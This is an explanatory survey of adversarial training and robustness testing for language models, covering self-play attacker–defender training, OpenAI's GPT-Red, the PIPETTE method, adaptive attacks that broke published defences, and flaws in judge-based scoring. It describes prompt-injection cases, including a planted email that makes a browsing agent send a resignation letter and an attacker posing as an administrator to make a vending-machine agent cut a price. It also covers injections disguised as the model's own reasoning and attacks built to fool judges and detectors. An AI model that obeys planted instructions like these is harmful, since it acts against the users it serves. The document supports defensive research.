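Text classifiers can't refuse, so researchers measure the downside of adversarial training as lost accuracy on unaltered text. Howe and colleagues found little or no loss, but results for older classifiers are mixed. When Meng and Wattenhofer trained networks on synonym attacks, accuracy gradually fell on unaltered film reviews but not on unaltered news items.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares several training methods on BERT. The table shows results for models trained on IMDB film reviews and tested on both IMDB and Yelp business reviews. The attack figures are averages over four word-replacement attacks. The word-swap row shows the most robust of the three word-swap methods tested. Back-translation means translating a review into another language and back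 before training, without attacking the model.

| Training | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy | Attack success | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 63.8% | 79 |
| Word swaps | 92.7% | 89.2% | 49.2% | 1,494 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 93.8% | 92.1% | 66.2% | 158 |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 91.5% | 41.6% | 211 |

Training on word swaps improved robustness but made the model less accurate, especially on the unfamiliar Yelp reviews. Perturbing embeddings did the reverse. Back-translation gave the best robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, even though it never searched for the model's weaknesses. On a set of shorter film reviews, however, it gave about the same robustness as word-swap training. Altinisik and colleagues suggest this is because longer reviews allow more varied translations.

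The averages also hide poor transfer between attacks. Training on one kind of word-swap attack cut that attack's success rate on IMDB from 59.5% to 51.1%, but raised another attack's from 80.6% to 86.5%.

Altinisik and colleagues think word swaps reduce accuracy because some change a text's meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels. Meng and Wattenhofer's results don't fit this explanation well. People correctly labelled 92% of the original film reviews and 90% of the attacked ones. For news items, the figures were 90% and 81%. If wrong labels were the main cause, training should have reduced accuracy more on news than on film reviews.

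## What happens when an attacking model is retrained along with the defender?

Training on attacks mostly protects a model against the strategies those attacks use, so iterated retraining needs a steady supply of attacks that use new strategies. People wrote these attacks in the rounds from 2019 to 2022. Developers can instead train a second model to attack, rewarding it whenever it breaks the latest defender. In experiments, this produced more robust models than training on a fixed set of attacks or against an attacker that never changed. It works less well when the attacking model keeps repeating one trick that works.

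### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The model is trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

Each game starts with a plain request, which is harmful half the time and harmless the other half. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. The same model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. It reasons before each turn, but neither side sees the other's reasoning. Finally, a judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

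The reward has one part for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes score as follows:

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything does well on harmful requests but gives up two points on every harmless one. The attacker gets an extra reward for keeping each request's original intent, so the defender continues to receive both harmful and harmless requests.

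### What would an equilibrium guarantee?

In the main game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt earns a reward of at least zero, which they count as safe. For the proof, they assume that a plain refusal earns exactly zero.

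The argument takes two steps. Let V be the defender's average reward at equilibrium.

1. The defender could earn zero by refusing everything. Since switching to that strategy wouldn't help it, V must be at least zero.
2. The attacker could send any single prompt every time. Since that wouldn't help it either, no prompt can earn the defender less than V.

Every prompt therefore earns the defender at least zero, including prompts the attacker never sent during training.

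The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, because a harmful answer that the judge rates as safe doesn't contradict the theorem. If the defender's answers vary at random, the argument covers only the average reward for each prompt, so an occasional harmful answer remains possible. The defender also needs a safe fallback, which refusal provides against jailbreaks but not against prompt injections.

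### Why training can cycle or stall

Training may also never reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that getting to an exact one is hard in practice.

Suppose a spam filter has time to check each message for misspelt product names or a fake invoice layout, but not both. The spammer switches to whichever trick the filter isn't checking for, so retraining can go in circles, as it did for the filter that discarded its old samples. At equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal odds, and half of the spam gets through. An equilibrium can therefore be unsafe if the defender has no safe option.

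Training stalls when the rewards no longer distinguish good attacks from bad ones. A common method generates a group of attacks on the same task and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If every attack in the group fails, or every one succeeds, none is better than average and the attacker learns nothing. An attacker with one reliable trick therefore gets little training signal to find another.

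### How well did self-play work?

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, and the table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B. Defender-only training used a fixed set of attacks. Some versions were also trained on ordinary requests with answers from the original model. The two attack columns give the share of disguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak that drew a harmful answer. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, after adjusting for length.

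| Further training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | XSTest harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, ordinary requests | 12.2% | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, ordinary requests | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

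Self-play made the model more robust than fixed attacks did, and it caused no over-refusal on XSTest. However, the quality of the model's answers fell sharply when the training data included no ordinary requests. Adding them restored the quality but lost some of the robustness. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, which could explain part of its advantage. On a third set of jailbreaks, the two versions trained with ordinary requests did equally well.

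The trained model still fell short of the theorem's guarantee. PAIR attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. An attack that builds up over several messages succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, but the game allowed only one message per side, so the model was never trained on such attacks.

Self-play kept the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of 35 known ones. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

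### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, the attacking model that Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. It started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. A program picks a task, a defender and the place where the attack will go, such as one search result.
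2. The attacker receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and the information that the threat model allows.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It then submits a final version, and only that version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn nothing.
5. The defender works on the task with the attack in place.
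6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted the attack and completed the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the checks in step 4, the attacker could win by making changes that no real attacker could make. Some checks are ordinary programs that can enforce a length limit or the format of a search result. Others use a language model. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

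Attackers also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one case, the defender had instructions never to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese reply as a violation. Training on many such cases could teach the defender to avoid Chinese rather than to resist attacks.

The defender earns no reward for stopping early, because it also has to finish its task. Wallace and colleagues got a wide range of tasks by converting the ones they already used to train their models' ordinary skills, including web research, email and coding.

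Early runs with a single defender often ended with the attacker using a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that resisted different kinds of attack pushed the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. In one test, the researchers trained an attacker against nine models whose weights stayed fixed. Attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had learned more than a single trick that works on every model.

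### Does retraining the attacker help?

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks when prompted. The second was also frozen but could test its attacks on the defender and revise them. The third trained through self-play. Self-play improved the defender fastest and left it the most robust to direct prompt injections held out of training.

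This shows that training the attacker helps, but not that both sides need to train at the same time. Testing whether they do would have required a fourth attacker, trained in advance and then frozen. The researchers did train attackers against fixed defenders. These attackers became good at breaking the defender they trained against, but they did worse against others and were more likely to repeat themselves.

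The researchers also tested saved versions of the attacker on earlier and later versions of the defender to see whether training had gone in circles. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every version, whereas circular training would have left some of them weak against early defenders. The attacks also became more sophisticated. Early ones simply told the defender to ignore its instructions, while later ones disguised the planted text as the defender's own reasoning.

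GPT-Red also broke a system it had never trained on, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over a chat service. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then posed as an administrator and got the real one to cut an item's price to 50 cents. It also got the agent to cancel another customer's order.

### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its models up to GPT-5.5, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Less capable versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, so a slower loop also ran from one release to the next.

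| Test | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections disguised as the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Held-out indirect injections, several sets | Resisted more than 50% on every set, up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in scenarios from a 2025 public contest | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the same contest | None succeeded |

Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the held-out sets difficult. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they kept all coding tasks with planted instructions out of the training. The model's robustness carried over to the harder attacks and to the new kind of task, but a substantial share of the held-out attacks still succeeded. Scoring errors account for some of these apparent successes.

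The improvement over GPT-5.1 reflects other changes made over several releases as well as training on GPT-Red's attacks. The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, so GPT-Red may have succeeded at least once in a larger share of the scenarios. GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so this test can't show how the model would fare against an independent attacker with different methods.

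Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". They have trained GPT-Red less on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages, and plan to extend it to these.

### When a more successful attacker gives worse training data

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often provides better training data. They used two existing reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trained against a frozen model on 560 agent tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. They then trained the model on the successful attacks from one attacker or the other, and attacked it with three new methods on 40 tasks from a different benchmark.

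Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. Yet the most effective of the three new attack methods succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, and 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

That is a difference of eight tasks out of 40. In two other comparisons, PISmith's data also produced a weaker defender, but only by one or two tasks, and in a fourth it produced a slightly stronger one. The model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks may also have been less capable in general, which would make it less likely to complete an attacker's task. Without any attack, it finished 54.6% of users' tasks, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on PISmith's attacks. A higher success rate therefore doesn't guarantee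 better training data, but these results don't establish that it usually makes the data worse.

### Collapse onto a few strategies

He et al. suspect that many of PISmith's additional successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. Each strategy is a way to override the user's instructions, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or presenting the planted request as an item on a to-do list. A model trained on ten thousand versions of the first strategy may learn little about the second.

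Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start.

To measure the variety of attack strategies, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They combined the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies, then scored how well it explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising early in training, even though PISmith kept finding successful attacks.

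With other attack methods too, a higher success rate can come with less variety. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, gave two search methods the same number of attempts against an agent. One refined an attack already known to work well and broke 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of 34 known techniques. The other tried every technique in turn and broke 42.9%, but with 31 techniques. They didn't train a defender on either set of attacks, so they couldn't say which would be more useful for training.

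In an earlier experiment they cite, adding attacks that clustered around two templates to the defenders' training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. This result fits the coverage argument.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE, the method He and colleagues developed, gives the attacker an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before:

reward for novelty = S × (1 − E)

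S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. E, the explanation score, measures how well the current dictionary of strategies explains the attack. A successful attack with an E of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't earn a reward by writing nonsense.

The program regularly updates its dictionary of attack strategies but keeps the old ones. If it kept only recent strategies, the attacker could return to an old one and earn the reward again. Replay protects a defender from forgetting in much the same way.

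PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the Qwen3-4B training tasks, slightly more than PISmith, and its explanation score rose to about 0.60. The table shows the success rate of the most effective of the three new attacks after training on each attacker's data. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
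|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's data gave the best result in all four settings, so an attacker can be both successful and useful for training. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's but didn't reliably give better results.

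Unlike the self-play methods, PIPETTE trains its attacker against a frozen model and trains the defender afterwards. These results therefore apply to one-off augmentation with better attacks, not to iterated retraining.

### Keeping the agent useful

Supervised training gave the lowest attack success rates but made the agents less useful. On PIPETTE's data, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40.2% to 29.9%. Reinforcement learning reduced the share only to 35.1%.

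Simple reinforcement learning gives the agent only one score for a long series of steps. The score is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the planted text but fails to finish the task gets the same 0 as one that forwards the user's private messages, so the agent can't tell from the score which mistake to correct.

PIPETTE's defender training gives more detailed feedback. It rewards the agent for checking whether new material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores every token the agent writes after encountering the attack:

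token score = log( p_ignore / p_follow )

To calculate this, the program gives the model the exact location of the planted text, once with an instruction to ignore the text and once with an instruction to obey it. p_ignore is the token's probability under the first instruction, and p_follow is its probability under the second. If p_ignore is 0.6 and p_follow is 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the values are swapped, the score is −1.1. This method works only during training, because the location of an attack is unknown in deployment.

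After this training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, both slightly more than before any training against attacks. The table shows results against a search that revised its attack up to 248 times per task.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | User's task completed under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% → 2.5% | 32.5% → 30.0% |
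| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% → 5.0% | 97.5% → 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% → 10.0% | 85.0% → 82.5% |

The agents became much more robust and lost little of their usefulness. However, a model with only 4 billion weights wrote the attacks, and it had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker that knew how the defence worked would probably succeed more often. The test also covered only 40 tasks, so a 5% success rate means two attacks succeeded.

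### Loops in deployed products

Companies already use attacking models to update products in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such loop for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and let it test each draft attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage because outsiders can't see that reasoning.

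In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the agent on newly discovered attacks, prioritizing those the agent still failed to resist, and released the retrained version to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and can incorporate techniques it sees real attackers using.

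The announcement doesn't give success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks anyone is unlikely to ever fully solve it. Its stated aim is to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

Google runs similar programmes for its Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) built a system that continually attacks Gemini, because finding attacks by hand was too slow for models that change quickly. For Gemini in Workspace, its email and office software, Google also employs human red teams and catalogues new attacks found inside and outside the company.

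Damianakis and Psounis report that Google rewards its Gemini 4 attacking system for finding new ways to manipulate a model rather than rewording old ones, which is also PIPETTE's remedy for collapse. They also cite a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that shows why this is needed. An earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, which makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't explore it fully.

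Training a model against one route of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained early versions of a Claude model to recognise instructions planted in tool output. Those versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text the user had pasted into the chat.

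## How can a claim of robustness be tested?

Developers often support a claim of robustness by running a fixed list of known attacks against a model and reporting how few succeed. The result applies only to those attacks, and a real attacker can try another when one fails. A stronger test lets the attack change in response to the defence. For a few narrow kinds of edit to the input, researchers can prove that no such edit will succeed as an attack, but they can't do this for unrestricted rewording.

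### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

These attacks adapted to the model's answers. Each began with candidate prompts, scored the results, and used the most promising prompts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, with an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and with a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best and checked the successes by hand.

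Three of the defences train the model on attacks:

- Meta SecAlign protects agents from prompt injection. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the search reached 96%.
- Circuit Breakers protects against jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of harmful requests. In Hu and colleagues' tests, on different requests, GCG and PAIR had each succeeded less than 10% of the time against this defence.
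- StruQ is meant to stop text inside a document from redirecting the model. The attacker had to make the model produce a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, and it succeeded in every case tested.

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They point out that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only through training that optimises attacks inside the training loop, and only to the kind of attack used there. The three failures are therefore stronger evidence against one-off augmentation than against iterated retraining.

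Another of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, did use a min-max objective, and it failed too. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the detector doesn't repeat the word. The attacker learned to redefine the user's task in terms that Data Sentinel didn't flag. The target model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence.

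Defences that need no retraining of the main model did little better. Two prompting methods that emphasise the user's real request let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of injections, but more than 95% of those found by the search. Three of four filters that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

An attack can be adaptive because it responds to the model's answers or because its designer knows how the defence works. Both kinds of adaptation were tested against a defence called MELON, which runs an agent twice and replaces the user's request in the second run with a neutral one to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it. An attack that used the model's answers to search for effective injections succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. With a full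 description of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found injections that took effect only in the first run.

People still found attacks that the automated search missed. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants together succeeded in 100%. A case counted as broken if any of several hundred contestants broke it, so the comparison favours people and doesn't show that a typical contestant would beat the search. The combined result is still relevant to developers whose products have many users, because many people could attack those products too.

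The percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because each was tested on its own benchmark with its own choice of attack. The attackers also had advantages that an outsider may lack. Against the filters, for instance, the search had access to the filter's confidence that each attempt was an attack. But the contestants had only limited feedback and still broke every defence they faced.

### Three models under the same attacks

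More recent commercial models show similar gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The first round, published in June, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

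An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks. The fixed disguises included codes, ciphers and stock role-play scenarios. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model reworded each request once, without access to any answers. In the tree search, it wrote several versions, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest in up to three steps. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

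| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search, average | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The tree search broke Opus 4.8 about 50 times as often as the fixed disguises did, and Fable 5 more than 100 times as often. A developer who tested only the disguises would have concluded that both of these earlier models were almost perfectly robust.

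The newest model was the least robust overall, mainly because persuasion worked much better on it. But on requests involving child safety, the tree search succeeded 5.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, down from 10.2% against Fable 5. So an operator who upgrades a model can't assume the old test results still apply, even if the new version is better in the area that worried them most.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty responses. It returned text in 56% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only the attempts that returned text, the tree search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% against Fable 5.1, but the success rates for persuasion still differed widely among the three models. An empty response does protect against a harmful request, but Franco sent no harmless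 requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 also failed to answer those.

The drop in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it appears in the table, because Franco used a newer attacking model in the second round. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates in every category, whereas the rate for child safety fell. The new attacker is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could explain some of it. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much.

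### What should a test include?

Many studies still report little beyond a single success rate. Xu and colleagues compared 28 surveys, benchmarks and frameworks on jailbreaks and found that 20 rated attacks by success rate alone.

A test should use kinds of attack that the developer left out of training, since new samples of a familiar kind mostly measure how well the model learned that kind. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and give human testers full details of them. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red can help too, provided the model wasn't trained on its attacks.

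Testers should also report how the attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts. Suppose one spam filter lets through 2% of advertisements after ten tries at each and 60% after a thousand, while another lets through 5% and 10%. The first looks better in a short test but is much worse against a spammer who keeps trying. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, call for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a tester can stop searching as soon as the result looks good.

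When several attacks are available, a request should count as broken if any of them works. If one attack succeeds on 90% of requests and nine others never succeed, the average success rate is only 9%, even though 90% of requests can be broken.

One of those attacks should be repeating the same request, at more than one temperature. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of two Llama 2 chatbots, a single answer to a plain harmful request was harmful about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with the temperature, because more requests had a small chance of succeeding.

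A test of robustness to attacks should also include harmless requests. Niloy and Rahaman found that adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut the number of successful attacks on one chatbot from ten out of 20 to two, and on another from nine to one. They didn't measure how often the reminder made the chatbots refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from these results whether the models had become better at recognising attacks or just more reluctant to answer.

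The tester also has to make sure that the attacks took place. In preliminary work for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In the main experiment, even a model fine-tuned to write them refused three times, each time when it was supposed to attack Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scoring program that didn't check for these refusals would have counted those turns as successful resistance by Gemini. The experiment had only 15 conversations, too few to compare the models' robustness, but the problem could affect a test of any size.

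### How judges change the ranking

The results also depend on who decides whether an answer is harmful. Franco kept each judge's verdicts, so readers can see how the combined results for persuasion and tree search change depending on how many judges must agree.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
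| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the least robust if one or two judges are enough to count an answer as harmful, and Fable 5.1 is the least robust if more judges must agree. Of the 6,840 answers the judges reviewed, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0%.

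Cruder scoring can change a ranking even more. In Niloy and Rahaman's comparison of seven chatbots, Llama 3.1 ranked least robust when a program looked for refusal phrases and second most robust when a model judged the content.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't make the comparison fair. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected measured share is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

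A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so it flags 46% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. The second system looks less safe only because the judge flags its answers more readily.

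A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both systems, this gives the correct 50%. To estimate the error rates, people must label a sample of answers, including some that the judge rated safe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judges' accuracy separately for each model and each kind of jailbreak, because both can affect the errors.

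*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from attacked chatbots. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the judges didn't reliably improve accuracy, and for some requests they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

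Judges make mistakes less often in normal testing than these figures suggest. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. The four judges were also older and more specialised than the ones on Franco's panel. But the result means that agreement among five judges is no substitute for human labels, and Franco didn't have people check the results on a large scale.

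Judges' mistakes matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts at a request, the chance that the judge has flagged at least one answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest once each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

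The paper's suggested remedy is to collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a quarter of flagged answers are harmful, one flagged answer gives only a 25% chance that the attack worked. Ten give a 94% chance that at least one is harmful, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. But a judge that misinterprets a request could make the same mistake ten times.

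People who check the judges have to read the whole answer. In a small sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth of the answers began with something like a refusal but usually went on to provide the harmful content. A checker who read only the first sentence of these answers would have marked correct judgments as wrong.

Attackers can also target the judge. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), long endings found by automated search can substantially raise a judge's scores, and a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. An attack that uses a judge's score to guide its search may therefore succeed by fooling the judge instead of the target. Tests of prompt injection can often avoid this problem, because an ordinary program can check whether the agent forwarded the private messages.

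### What does a run of failed attacks prove?

Even with a perfect judge, a limited number of trials leaves some uncertainty. Suppose an attack fails in 100 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. At that rate, another 100 trials would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

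If an attack fails in all n trials, the upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Even after 10,000 straight failures, the rate could still be 0.03%, which would let through 300 of a spammer's million messages.

The rate measured in a small test with a few successes is uncertain too. The 5% that He and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-27B came from only 40 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Published results often omit these intervals. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

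The calculation also assumes independent trials, so a hundred attempts at one request give little information about other requests. As with the 6,000 failed attempts on the email assistant, the limit applies only to the kind of attack tested. Running more of the fixed injections against Meta SecAlign would have made the estimated 2% attack success rate more precise, but it would not have revealed the 96% rate that the adaptive search achieved.

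### Proving that no substitution works

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical proof. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved robustness for classifiers against an attacker who swaps words for similar ones. They gave each word a list of up to eight substitutes and let the attacker replace any number of words. A typical film review in their data had about 10^31 possible versions, too many to test one by one.

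Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain the result for every allowed version of the input. For example, a spam filter might give each word a score and block a message if the total is above zero. In the message "free prize", "free" and its listed substitutes might score between 0.6 and 0.9, and "prize" and its listed substitutes between −0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible total is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so no combination of listed substitutes can get the message through. This proof takes one calculation instead of a separate test for every combination.

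A real classifier represents each word by many numbers and processes them in several layers. The method finds the lowest and highest value of each number across the permitted substitutes, then calculates the resulting range of every value in each later layer, up to the final label. These ranges can be wider than necessary because they include combinations of numbers that no actual word has, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. A successful proof guarantees that the classifier labels every permitted version of that text correctly.

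Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers to be easier to certify by minimising a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the worst-case loss. They gradually widened the range of permitted substitutes during training. The table shows accuracy on text with substitutions chosen to mislead the model.

| Training | IMDB film reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
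| One-off augmentation | 35% | 71% |
| Certified | 75% | 75% |

One-off augmentation came close to certified training on SNLI, probably because the sentences are short and have far fewer possible altered versions. The film reviews are longer, and a fixed set of altered examples missed many of the combinations of changes that fooled the model.

These classifiers were much smaller than modern language models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers, and for BERT they become too wide to prove anything.

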